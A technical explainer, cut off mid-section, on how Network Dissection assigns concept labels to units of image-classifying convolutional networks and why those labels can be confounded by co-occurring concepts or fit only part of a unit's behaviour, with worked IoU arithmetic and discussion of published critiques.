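# When a unit's concept label misleads: co-occurring concepts and partial fit in Network Dissection

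## How does Network Dissection give a unit its label?

Network Dissection labels a single unit inside an image-processing neural network with a word, such as "car" or "chequered". Researchers run a large collection of annotated images through the network, note where in each image the unit responds most strongly, and look for the annotated concept that best covers the same places. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Network Dissection* to measure how interpretable a network's insides are, so that they could compare networks. The labels are also used to explain what a network is doing, which makes the accuracy of each label much more important.

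### Units and activation maps

Network Dissection labels units in convolutional neural networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of learned weights (a filter) slides over the output of the layer below. At each position it produces one number, the activation, which is high where the local pattern matches the weights. The numbers from one filter form a grid called the activation map, which shows roughly where the filter's pattern appears in the image. A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer (the output of one filter), or another single scalar output inside a network, whose activation someone wants to explain.

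AlexNet, a 2012 network that supplied much of the early evidence, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, with 96 units in the first and 256 in the last. Each position in an activation map depends on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field, which is larger in deeper layers. Training adjusts the weights until the final answer is right ("kitchen" for a photograph of a kitchen), and what the intermediate units respond to is a by-product. Some units still appear to respond to a single recognizable concept. Bau and colleagues, for example, point to a unit that fires on table lamps in a network trained to classify places.

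### Broden, the probing dataset

A probing dataset is the set of annotated images on which someone tests a unit. It need not be the set that trained the network. For Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues assembled Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset) out of five existing collections. In the slides of their conference talk, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) put its size at 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts fall into six categories:

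| Category | Classes | Source | Average images per class | Annotation covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | generated automatically | 59,250 | pixels |

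The class counts add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one category. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released picks a "primary" category for each label, which would be unnecessary if every label had only one.

Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped positional words such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least 10 images. One pixel can carry several labels. A pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" is labelled "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black", so a unit's activation there counts towards its score for all three labels. Scene and texture labels are even less precise, since a "kitchen" label covers every pixel of the photograph, including any window or cat.

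### From activations to a label

The procedure involves no training. Bau and colleagues pass every Broden image $x$ through the network and store the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each unit $k$. They then pool all of the unit's activations, over every position in every image, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

The threshold is set separately for each unit, so every unit gets roughly the same amount of "strong" activation, whether its highest values are far above the rest or only slightly above them. Half a percent of Broden is about the area of 317 full images, though it is scattered in patches over many more. The tight threshold was a deliberate choice. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found that looser thresholds gave more units generic colour and texture labels, while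 tighter ones found fewer objects.

An activation map is much coarser than Broden's annotations, so Bau and colleagues next enlarge it with bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between neighbouring values with weighted averages. They anchor each value at the centre of its receptive field. The pixels where the enlarged map $S_k(x)$ reaches the threshold form the activation mask, $M_k(x)$.

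The mask now has the same form as an annotation, a set of pixels, and the two can be laid over each other. For a concept $c$ with annotated pixels $L_c(x)$, the score is the intersection over union:

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Both sums run over the whole dataset before the division, so images with a lot of the concept count more than images with a little, unlike in an average of per-image scores. Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels, the annotation for "wheel" covers 150, and they share 50. The union is then 200 pixels, and the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. The IoU combines two other ratios that can be calculated from the same counts. Activation coverage is the share of the mask that lies on the concept, here 50 out of 100. Concept coverage is the share of the concept on which the unit fires, here 50 out of 150.

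Bau and colleagues compute a concept's IoU only over images that have at least one label from that concept's category, rather than over the whole dataset. They do this because Broden's sources annotate different things. Pictures from the texture collection have no object outlines, for example, so a unit that correctly detected a car in one would appear to be wrong. The restriction is sensible, but it means that two candidate labels for the same unit can be scored on different images. A texture concept is scored only on texture images, so the unit's response to street scenes doesn't affect that concept's IoU.

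A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a unit's label can leave much of its behaviour undescribed. Several concepts may exceed the threshold for the same unit, and Bau and colleagues keep only the top-ranked one, though their released code also outputs the best concept in each of the six categories, with its score. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ordering of networks stable. This is a good reason to use the threshold for comparing networks, which was its purpose, but it has little bearing on whether any particular label is correct.

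Scores well above the threshold are common but not typical. For an AlexNet trained on Places365, a set of photographs in 365 scene categories, the talk slides give a "car" unit an IoU of 0.13 and a "road" unit 0.15. Of the 256 units in the same layer, conv5, 81 pass as object detectors, covering 40 different objects. In a unit-by-unit report on one Places-trained AlexNet, MIT CSAIL lists 99 of 256 conv5 units at 0.04 or above across all concept categories, and many of these score between 0.04 and 0.06.

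Bau and colleagues tested whether such matches are just what one would expect from trying 1,197 labels on every unit. They randomly rotated the conv5 representation of an AlexNet, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer holds the same information, and a network can use it equally well, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The matches therefore reflect something particular about the original units. However, a confounded match would presumably also weaken under rotation, so the result supports looking at single units but doesn't show that their labels are correct.

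Zhou and colleagues list several biases of their method. It misses concepts absent from Broden ("the corner of a room"), concepts finer than Broden's (the leg of a wooden stool) and concepts that a group of units represents jointly, and upscaling may shift a mask by a few pixels. Nearly all of these biases might leave a unit without a label it should have. The list does not include wrong labels, although an absent concept can also cause one when the unit is labelled with the nearest annotated concept instead.

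Later methods loosened some of the constraints. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), the concept list is independent of the probing images, so the concepts can come from any text and the images need no annotation. *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating such explanations, still attributes the same three restrictions to Network Dissection: pixel-level annotation, a fixed vocabulary and one concept per unit.

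### The original check against human judgement

Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the labels. They used AlexNet trained on Places205, a scene collection with 205 categories, and compared the labels with human-written descriptions from an earlier study. In that study, three people had each written a short phrase describing the image patches that activated a unit most. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk first confirmed which of these phrases were valid, and only units with a confirmed phrase counted as interpretable. Raters then saw 15 images for each such unit, with its most strongly activating regions highlighted, and voted yes or no on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Human phrases and Network Dissection labels came in random order, and the raters did not know which was which.

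| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human-written phrase rated descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection label rated descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

In conv5, raters accept the method's labels at a rate within 20 percentage points of the rate for human phrases. The gap is much larger in conv1, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden, whose colour and texture words suit only a minority of the units there. The breakdown by Zhou and colleagues shows that acceptance in conv5 varies widely by type of unit. Raters accepted 75% of the method's labels on object units, 86% on scene units and 39% on texture units. They accepted 81% of the human phrases on scene units and 96% on texture units.

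These percentages leave out the 62 conv5 units for which people had no valid description, so 71% is not the success rate for the whole layer. More importantly, raters saw only 15 of more than 63,000 images for each unit. Those images came from the very top of the unit's activations, which the method had already limited to the top 0.5%, so a label can fit all 15 and still not fit the next thousand. Raters were also asked whether the phrase described *most* of the patches. If every patch shows a wheel on a car, "wheel" and "car" are both reasonable answers, and we can't tell from the votes which one the unit responds to.

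Network Dissection labelled one unit in conv4 "crosswalk", while the human description was "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues treat this as a different description of a visual concept. Either label may be an adequate caption for the unit's top images, but the two are quite different claims about the unit. If horizontal lines activate it, it should also fire on window blinds and flights of steps, and it should not fire on a crosswalk seen from an angle at which the stripes run vertically. Bau and colleagues report a similar case in the same layer, a unit that people described as "windows" and the method labelled "chequered".

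### Two ways for the name to mislead

The crosswalk unit's label could mislead in two ways. It may be confounded, meaning that the concept won because it accompanies what the unit responds to, not because it drives the unit. Crosswalks have stripes, so a stripe unit overlaps with "crosswalk" wherever the annotators outlined one. This can happen with any co-occurring concepts, meaning concepts whose annotations tend to appear in the same pixels or the same images, such as a wheel and a car, or a car and a street. The label may also be a partial fit, describing some of the unit's activations but missing many others, as when the unit fires on crosswalks but also on blinds, steps and bookshelves. A single label can have both problems. A genuine detector would respond to the concept even without the things that usually accompany it, and would stay inactive when only those things are present. The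 IoU alone cannot establish this, because it measures overlap only in the images the dataset contains. On their project page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues note that they updated the methods in 2020 and went on to investigate the causal role of units.

A few wrong labels may not matter much for counting detectors, but they do for explaining a prediction. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a network's last-layer units, so that the score for a class is a weighted sum, $s = \sum_n w_n x_n$, where $x_n$ is the total activation of unit $n$ and $w_n$ its learned weight. They ranked the units by $w_n x_n$ and offered the labels of the top ones as the explanation. For a photograph that the classifier correctly called "gardening", the labels were person, arm, plate and potted plant. "Plate" is an unexpected label for a gardening scene. The photograph may have contained a plate, or the unit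 may respond to pale round shapes and "plate" was the closest label in Broden. The ranking would be the same in both cases, since the labels aren't used in the sum, but in the second case the explanation would mislead the reader about why the classifier answered as it did.

Other analyses use the labels in their calculations. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) ranks concepts by the mean relevance of all units that share a Network Dissection label, so one mislabelled unit distorts the figures for both the concept it was given and the one it should have had. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) sorts labelled units into parent categories, as Network Dissection does, and concludes from the counts that a more extensively trained version of one network has more "animal" units and fewer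 units for animal parts. If some of the "animal" units respond to an ear or a patch of fur, part of that difference could be due to mislabelling.

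## How much of a unit's behaviour does a low-IoU label describe?

A label with an IoU of 0.04 can describe all of a unit's strongest activations or almost none of them, because many combinations of activation coverage and concept coverage give the same IoU. Activation coverage is the share of the mask that lies on the concept, and concept coverage is the share of the concept that lies in the mask. Activation coverage most directly measures how well the label describes the unit, but calculating it from the IoU requires knowing the size of the concept.

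### One score for very different units

Let $M$ be the number of pixels in a unit's activation mask, $L$ the number of pixels annotated with the concept, and $I$ the number they share, each summed over the dataset. The union counts the shared pixels once, so it contains $M + L - I$ pixels. Activation coverage is $a = I/M$ and concept coverage is $c = I/L$. Dividing the top and bottom of the IoU by $I$ gives

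$$IoU = \frac{I}{M + L - I} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{c} - 1}$$

In the earlier "wheel" example, $a$ was 1/2 and $c$ was 1/3, so the IoU is 1/(2 + 3 − 1), or 0.25. At the cut-off of 0.04, $1/a + 1/c$ must equal 26, and the relative size of the concept and the mask determines how the two coverages divide that total:

| Size of concept relative to mask | Activation coverage | Concept coverage |
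|---|---|---|
| 1/25 | 4% | 100% |
| 1/10 | 4.2% | 42% |
| equal | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10 times | 42% | 4.2% |
| 25 times | 100% | 4% |

Units in the top and bottom rows all have an IoU of 0.04. A unit in the top row fires on every pixel of the concept, but 96% of its mask lies elsewhere. In this extreme partial fit, the label describes very little of the unit's behaviour. A unit in the bottom row fires only on the concept, but on a small part of it, for example the strip of sky just above the horizon. The label "sky" would be incomplete for that unit, but true of every strong activation.

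Rearranging the identity gives activation coverage from a published score, if the relative sizes are known:

$$a = \frac{IoU}{1 + IoU}\left(1 + \frac{L}{M}\right)$$

For the "car" unit, which has an IoU of 0.13, activation coverage would be 23% if cars and the mask took up equal areas, and higher if cars took up more area than the mask.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) measured both coverages for single-concept labels chosen by Network Dissection. They used AlexNet and newer convolutional networks, with two probing datasets. ADE20K is a collection of densely annotated scenes, and Pascal is annotated only for colours, objects and parts.

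| Network and probing dataset | Mean IoU | Mean activation coverage | Mean concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ADE20K | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DenseNet161, ADE20K | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ResNet18, Pascal | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, ADE20K | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| AlexNet, ADE20K | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The first three rows have the same mean IoU, but activation coverage is more than three times as high in the third as in the second. The identity holds for each unit but not for averages, so the rows don't satisfy it exactly. In every row, more than three quarters of the average mask lies outside the labelled concept. In the first row, the standard deviation of activation coverage across individual units is 0.17, which is larger than the mean, so some labels fit far better than 14% and many fit worse. The mask holds only the top 0.5% of activations,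 so none of these figures describes a unit's weaker activations.

IoU and activation coverage can also rank labels differently. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) labelled 512 units of a ResNet18 with combinations of up to three concepts. For the highest range of activations, labels based on human annotations had a mean IoU of 0.070 and activation coverage of 0.183. When the concept masks came from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary instead, IoU fell to 0.065 but activation coverage rose to 0.213, so the labels with the lower IoU accounted for more of what the units did.

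### How size limits the score

The IoU also has a ceiling that has nothing to do with how well the unit detects the concept. Suppose the mask covers a share $m$ of the pixels and the concept a share $p$. The overlap can't exceed the smaller of the two, and the union can't be smaller than the larger, so

$$IoU_{max} = \frac{\min(m, p)}{\max(m, p)}$$

Network Dissection fixes $m$ at 0.5%. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels therefore cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 (0.5/12.5 = 0.04), and neither can one that covers less than 0.02%. A unit that fired only on such a concept, in every image that contained it, would still not count as a detector.

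Every pixel in Broden carries one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels and the best possible IoU for it is 0.055. A perfect detector of an average colour would only just pass, and no unit could pass for a colour that covers more than an eighth of the dataset. Small objects can cover too few pixels for any unit to pass. Suppose 30,000 images have object labels, and an object appears in 491 of them (the average for Broden's object classes) but takes up only 1% of each. Its total area is just under five full images, or about 0.016% of the pixels, so the best possible IoU for it is 0.033.

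These limits assume that the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels on every category's images, but Bau and colleagues fix that share only over the whole dataset. If a unit fires mostly on close-ups of textures, its mask might cover 3% of the pixels in the texture images, and texture concepts covering anywhere from 0.12% to 75% of those images' pixels could then reach an IoU of 0.04. The assumption is close to exact for colours, because nearly every image has colour labels, but it could be badly off for textures and scenes. Enlarging the activation map may also change the mask's share somewhat.

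A low IoU can mean that the label is poor, or that the label is good but names something much larger or smaller than the unit's mask. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a follow-up to Network Dissection, describes a unit that seems to fit the second case. This unit, from a scene classifier, has an IoU of only 0.09 for "airplane". Yet a threshold on its peak activation separates the two airplane classes in ImageNet (a large collection of object photographs) from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on airplanes and on everything else. The unit carries information about airplanes even though its mask outlines them poorly. Balanced accuracy can hide many false alarms when the concept is rare, and *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) measures those directly.

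The ResNet18 results of La Rosa and colleagues suggest that both explanations apply. The average unit fires somewhere on its labelled concept in 58% of the images that contain it, despite covering only 15% of the concept's pixels. Most of these labels are scenes, which fill the whole image, so a small mask could hardly cover them. But of the images on which the average unit fires strongly, only 14% have any of that activation on the labelled concept, and size is a much weaker explanation for this figure. In the rest, the unit is responding to something other than the labelled concept.

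### What chance alone would produce

Some overlap would occur even if a unit had nothing to do with a concept. If the mask and the concept were placed independently, they would share a fraction $mp$ of the pixels on average, which gives an expected IoU of approximately

$$IoU_{chance} \approx \frac{mp}{m + p - mp}$$

This is the coverage identity with $a = p$ and $c = m$, since the pixels in a randomly placed mask are as likely to fall on the concept as any others. With $m$ at 0.5%, the result is 0.0025 for a concept the same size as the mask. It rises as the concept grows but never exceeds 0.005. For any single concept, the 0.04 cut-off is therefore at least eight times the average score expected by chance.

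However, Network Dissection reports the highest score among up to 1,197 concepts. Each chance score varies around its expected value, especially for a rare concept, where overlap in a handful of images can make a large difference. Taking the maximum selects whichever concept happened to vary upwards most. If each of $K$ concepts had an independent probability $q$ of passing some score by chance, the probability that at least one would pass it is

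$$1 - (1 - q)^K$$

Suppose a given concept would reach a certain IoU by chance once in 1,000 tries. If 1,197 concepts were independent, the probability that at least one reached it would be 70%. For an IoU reached once in 10,000 tries, the probability would be 11%, so about 29 units in a layer of 256 would have such a match by chance. Real concepts aren't independent (the scores for "car" and "wheel" rise and fall together), so the effective number of tries is smaller, but the top score is still biased upwards. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) raise the related objection that IoU is used both to select the explanation and to grade it. Choosing the label on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would remove the inflation due to chance overlap.

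A mask scattered at random over thousands of images seems very unlikely to reach an IoU of 0.04 by chance. For a concept the same size as the mask, 7.7% of the mask would have to fall on the concept, against an expected 0.5%. But real activations have structure. A unit that responds to brightness or vertical edges will overlap with some objects much more than with others, whether or not it responds to those objects as such. A fairer baseline would keep this structure and remove only the special role of the unit.

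In Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, random mixtures of units still matched a fifth as many distinct concepts as the trained units did at the same IoU cut-off of 0.04. These matches are not pure chance, because the mixtures contain everything the trained units had learned. Still, a unit can evidently score above 0.04 for a concept that training has not dedicated it to.

La Rosa and colleagues provide a baseline by labelling units of untrained networks. They used several ranges of activation and labels that combine up to three concepts. The search returned what they call default labels, mostly combinations of colours such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". The chance formula predicts this, because when activations are unrelated to every concept, the expected score rises with the size of the concept, and combinations of colours are among the largest available.

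The formula also shows that a score can't be interpreted without knowing the size of the mask. Zhou and colleagues found that a unit selective for paintings and another selective for horses both get the label "brown" when the activation threshold is loose enough. They conclude that both units are generally sensitive to brown, which may well be true. But some of brown's advantage comes from the area it covers, since widening the mask from 0.5% to 4% of pixels would by itself raise the chance score of an average colour from about 0.005 to 0.029.

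### The dispute over the 0.04 cut-off

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviews the evidence that single units represent human concepts and finds the details of Network Dissection much less convincing than its story. He calls the IoU cut-off of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and notes that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. Even the best examples they show reach an IoU of only about 0.30. In ResNet, which ranked as the most interpretable network, he finds that only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while 37 units share the label "airplane".

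He is right that the explanation is missing. The arithmetic above partly justifies a low cut-off, though Bau and colleagues did not make this argument. With such a small mask, a high cut-off would rule out most concepts on size alone. At 0.5, for example, only concepts covering between 0.25% and 1% of the pixels could pass. The small mask is a good reason not to require a high IoU, but it doesn't make a low IoU informative.

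Freiesleben reads the scores a little too harshly. He takes an IoU of 0.30 to mean that the unit and the concept match "only to 30%", and describes the cut-off of 0.04 as highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases. But IoU is only the lowest possible value for the share of the mask that lies on the concept, and for the share of the concept that the mask covers. If the mask and the concept have equal areas, 46% of the mask lies on the concept at an IoU of 0.30, and 7.7% at 0.04. The correction raises the overlap considerably for the best units, but at the cut-off over 90% of the mask still lies outside the concept if the areas are equal.

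The claim about the small fraction of units also needs care, because Zhou and colleagues plot a "ratio of unique detectors", which is the number of distinct matched concepts divided by the number of units. This ratio is lower than the share of units that pass the cut-off whenever several units match the same concept. For example, 37 airplane units add only one to the count. In the AlexNet report from MIT CSAIL, 39% of the conv5 units reach the cut-off. The unmatched concepts are evidence against the idea that Freiesleben mainly criticises, that networks store human concepts one per unit. They are weaker evidence about whether the labels that units did receive are right.

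The 37 airplane units are more troubling for anyone who relies on the labels. They could be near-duplicates, or each could respond to something different, such as wings, tails, pale elongated shapes or open sky, with "airplane" as the closest available label. Bau and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that activates on white ellipsoids as well as jets. Having many detectors for an object doesn't indicate that they fit well, either, since Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.08) across the object classes of a ResNet between the number of units that detect an object and their average IoU.

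The closest thing to a reply came six years before the critique, when Bau and colleagues remarked that the ordering of networks is stable across cut-offs. Zhou and colleagues repeat this in the journal version, though their figures vary the activation threshold, not the IoU threshold. A later study of chest X-ray networks, *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), reuses 0.04 on the same grounds, that what matters is comparing the number of detectors between models. Its main dataset has bounding boxes for only eight diseases, so both the size limits and the number of chances for a lucky match differ from Broden's, and 0.04 need not mean the same thing on both datasets.

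This defence is reasonable for comparing networks. Suppose one network has 100 detectors and another has 60, and 40% of the labels are wrong in each. Removing the wrong ones leaves 60 and 36, so the order stays the same. The comparison requires only that labels be about equally unreliable in the two networks and that the count be fair. The fairness of the count is more doubtful than the choice of cut-off. Zhou and colleagues warn that counting distinct concepts may favour large networks, and their ranking depends on the measure, with ResNet first by number of distinct concepts and VGG first by number per unit. More units give more chances for a lucky match, but this can't fully explain the higher counts in larger networks, because widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 units to 768 added many new concepts, while widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

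None of this is evidence that any particular unit is named correctly. A unit is named after the concept with the highest IoU, and the cut-off only determines whether that name appears. Swapping all the "car" and "street" labels would leave the number of distinct concepts and the ranking of networks unchanged at every cut-off. A stricter cut-off would usefully remove many of the weakest labels, but a confounded label with a high score would remain. The later paper *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* treats the cut-off as optional and drops it in its experiments, so every unit gets a name, however low its best score.

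## How can a concept win a label that the unit does not encode?

A concept that doesn't drive a unit can become its label in four ways. First, an object shares pixels with its parts, materials, textures and colours. Second, an object shares images with the scene in which it usually appears. Third, enlarging a coarse activation map spreads it onto neighbouring regions. Fourth, the concept that does drive the unit may be missing from the vocabulary, so the unit is labelled with a concept that occurs alongside it.

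### One unit, three labels

Suppose a probing dataset has 1,000,000 pixels and a unit fires on 5,000 of them, the usual 0.5%. Of those 5,000 pixels, 4,500 are on car wheels and 300 are on other parts of cars, so 4,800 are on cars. All of these cars are in street scenes, and another 150 of the pixels are elsewhere in street scenes, so 4,950 are in street scenes. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity every image has labels from every category, so the same images count for all three concepts (wheel, car and street).

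| Concept | Annotated pixels | Shared with the mask | IoU | Activation coverage | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 6,000 | 4,500 | 4,500/6,500 = 0.69 | 90% | 0.003 |
| Car | 40,000 | 4,800 | 4,800/40,200 = 0.12 | 96% | 0.004 |
| Street | 100,000 | 4,950 | 4,950/100,050 = 0.049 | 99% | 0.005 |

Network Dissection labels this unit a wheel detector. Deleting "wheel" from the vocabulary doesn't change the unit, but its label becomes "car", with an IoU three times the 0.04 cut-off. If "car" is deleted too, the label becomes "street", with an IoU still above the cut-off.

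A stricter guard against chance matches wouldn't help. The IoU for "street" is about ten times the value expected by chance, because the unit fires almost exclusively in streets. More generally, any concept that contains the whole mask reaches the highest IoU its size allows, so it passes the cut-off unless it covers more than 12.5% of all pixels.

Choosing labels by activation coverage would make matters worse, since it favours the broadest concept, here "street". La Rosa and Gilpin encountered this with a network trained to classify bird species. They labelled its units using a segmentation model (a network that assigns a concept to each pixel) that recognized only a fixed list of everyday categories. For the highest range of activations, activation coverage averaged 0.674, while IoU averaged only 0.029. The labels were words like "bird" and "animal", which are true of nearly every activation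 in a set of bird photographs and so do not distinguish one unit from another.

### Shared pixels

In the invented dataset, every activation on a wheel counts toward the overlap with both "wheel" and "car", and "wheel" has the higher IoU only because the unit doesn't activate on 35,200 pixels of car. This is reasonable evidence that the unit doesn't respond to cars as a whole, but much weaker evidence about which property of the wheel matters.

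Tyres are also black. Suppose that 4,000 of the unit's 5,000 pixels are black and that black covers 90,000 pixels, about the average for a Broden colour. The IoU for "black" is then 4,000/91,000, or 0.044, so the unit would be labelled "black" if "street" were removed as well. The unit might depend on the colour, the round outline or the tread, and all three are in the same place. Materials and textures cause the same problem, as with the stripes of the "crosswalk" unit.

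### Shared images

An activation anywhere in a street photograph counts towards "street". The score for a scene therefore depends on which images make the unit fire and how much of each image the mask covers, but not on where the activation lies. A unit that responds only to wheels, only to kerbs or only to shop signs could get the label "street" if no other concept scores higher.

Conversely, an object can win the label of a unit that responds to the scene. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to expect this. It compares how well networks learn Broden's concepts and the scene classes of Places365, using average precision adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For example, "bathroom" was easier to learn than "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub"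 or "screen door", the concepts an explanation method had used to explain it. If a network recognizes bathrooms more readily than bathtubs, a unit labelled "bathtub" may be responding to the look of the whole room, and its activations may fall on the bathtub only because it fills much of the picture.

The comparison somewhat favors the scenes, because their figures come from a network trained on those classes, while the concept figures come from a linear classifier on top of features that another network had already learned. A network trained on the concepts would probably do better, but the networks examined with Network Dissection usually haven't been trained on them either.

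### Coarse activation maps

The last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 turns an image 224 pixels wide into a 7 × 7 grid, so neighbouring activations are 32 pixels apart. Suppose that one activation is high and all its neighbours are zero. Bilinear interpolation then makes the enlarged map fall away gradually. At a horizontal distance $x$ and a vertical distance $y$ from the centre, both under 32 pixels, its value is the peak multiplied by

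$$\left(1 - \frac{x}{32}\right)\left(1 - \frac{y}{32}\right)$$

If the unit's threshold is half the peak, the mask covers about 628 pixels. A wheel 20 pixels across covers about 314. Even if the mask is centred on the wheel, half of it lies on the door, the bumper and the road, and those pixels count towards "car" and "street" but not "wheel".

This makes little difference for large wheels. But suppose the cars in the invented dataset are mostly distant, and their wheels total only 590 pixels. If a unit fires on all of them and the rest of its 5,000-pixel mask spills over the edges, its IoU for "wheel" is at most 590/5,000, or 0.118. If 4,800 of the mask's pixels still lie on cars, its IoU for "car" is 0.119, so the unit is labeled "car".

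The position of an activation is also weak evidence of what caused it. A deep unit's receptive field can cover most of the image, so an activation centred on a wheel may depend on the bonnet above it or the tarmac below. A sharper activation map would stop the activation spilling into neighbouring regions, but it would not show which parts of the image the unit is responding to.

### Missing words

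Deleting "wheel" from the vocabulary is the simplest version of the fourth route, but a word can also be present and poorly annotated. If annotators had outlined only 800 of the 6,000 wheel pixels, and the mask still covered three quarters of those, the IoU for "wheel" would be 600/5,200, or 0.115, and "car" would win again. Bau and colleagues score a concept only on images with labels from its category. This helps by excluding images with no part labels, but it still includes an image where a cat's legs are outlined and the wheels behind the cat are not.

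Units can get absurd labels, even with high scores, when the probing images are very different from the training images. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled the same bird classifier's units using ADE20K's scenes. Among the best-matched concepts for the highest activations were "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328 (eight times the usual cut-off), and "car", with 0.22. Neither concept is in the bird dataset, and La Rosa and Gilpin treat these matches as hallucinations by the network. The units presumably respond to a feature that helps tell birds apart and that pool tables and cars also have, perhaps a colour or a smooth surface.

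### What the overlap can't decide

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, divide the IoU into parts that make the problem easier to see, although their purpose was to speed up the search for compositional labels. They call a pixel a unique element if it has exactly one annotation and a common element if it has several. For a given concept, let $I^U$ and $I^C$ be the numbers of unique and common pixels on which the unit fires, and let $E^U$ and $E^C$ be the numbers of unique and common pixels on which it doesn't. If the mask has $M$ pixels, then

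$$IoU = \frac{I^U + I^C}{M + E^U + E^C}$$

This is the ordinary IoU written differently. They illustrate it with an image of six pixels and three concepts, where 1 means that the unit fires or the concept is present:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Concept 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
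| Concept 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| Concept 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Type of pixel | common | common | unique | unique | common | common | |

Concept 2 wins, but both of the active pixels it covers also belong to concept 1, so the unit's activations don't favour one over the other. Concept 2 scores higher only because it covers one inactive pixel, while concept 1 covers two. Pixel 3 is the only active pixel that belongs to a single concept, and it belongs to concept 3, which ties for last place.

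In the invented dataset, "wheel" and "car" have no unique active pixels, because every active pixel on a wheel is also on a car, and every active pixel on a car is also in a street. If these three are the only concepts, the only unique active pixels are the 150 in streets but not on cars, and they support "street".

Nearly every Broden pixel with an object, part, material, texture or scene label also has a colour label, so multiple labels per pixel are normal. The few pixels with only one label have a colour label, so they count only towards colours. La Rosa and Gilpin say that labels in Broden overlap frequently, unlike those in the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, with 25 concepts, and an extended version of ADE20K, with 847, which have no overlaps. Using a dataset without overlaps rules out confounding from labels that share pixels, but concepts such as cars and roads still appear in the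 same images.

When two concepts have identical annotations, no overlap score can distinguish them. Any such score is calculated from the unit's mask and the concept's annotation, so both concepts must have the same IoU, activation coverage and concept coverage.

If the annotations differ slightly, the choice depends entirely on the pixels that have only one of the two labels. For "wheel" and "car", these are the parts of cars away from the wheels, and any wheels that aren't on cars. The second group may be tiny, and the IoU doesn't measure it separately. In the invented dataset, the unit misses 1,500 of the 6,000 wheel pixels, and its IoU is 0.69 regardless of which ones it misses. They could be the outer edges of car wheels, in which case the unit may be a wheel detector with a slightly small mask, or they could be every bicycle and cart wheel in the dataset, in which case the unit responds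 to wheels only when they are on cars.

### The same units with different labels

If a unit's label depends on which concepts happen to occur together in a dataset, changing the dataset should change the label. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by running Network Dissection on a ResNet18 trained on Places365, once with Broden's 19,733 ADE20K images and once with its 10,103 Pascal images, both annotated with objects and parts. Of the 123 units they compared, 60 (49%) received very different labels.

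The review copy of the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* gives a higher count, 69 of the 123. The two counts may differ because of different decisions about borderline pairs, but about half of the labels changed by either count. The 123 were the units in the layer that reached the cut-off on both datasets, so the comparison leaves out units that had a label on only one, whose labels are presumably no more stable.

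The supplement also scores each unit's two labels on both datasets, which gives some idea of why they changed:

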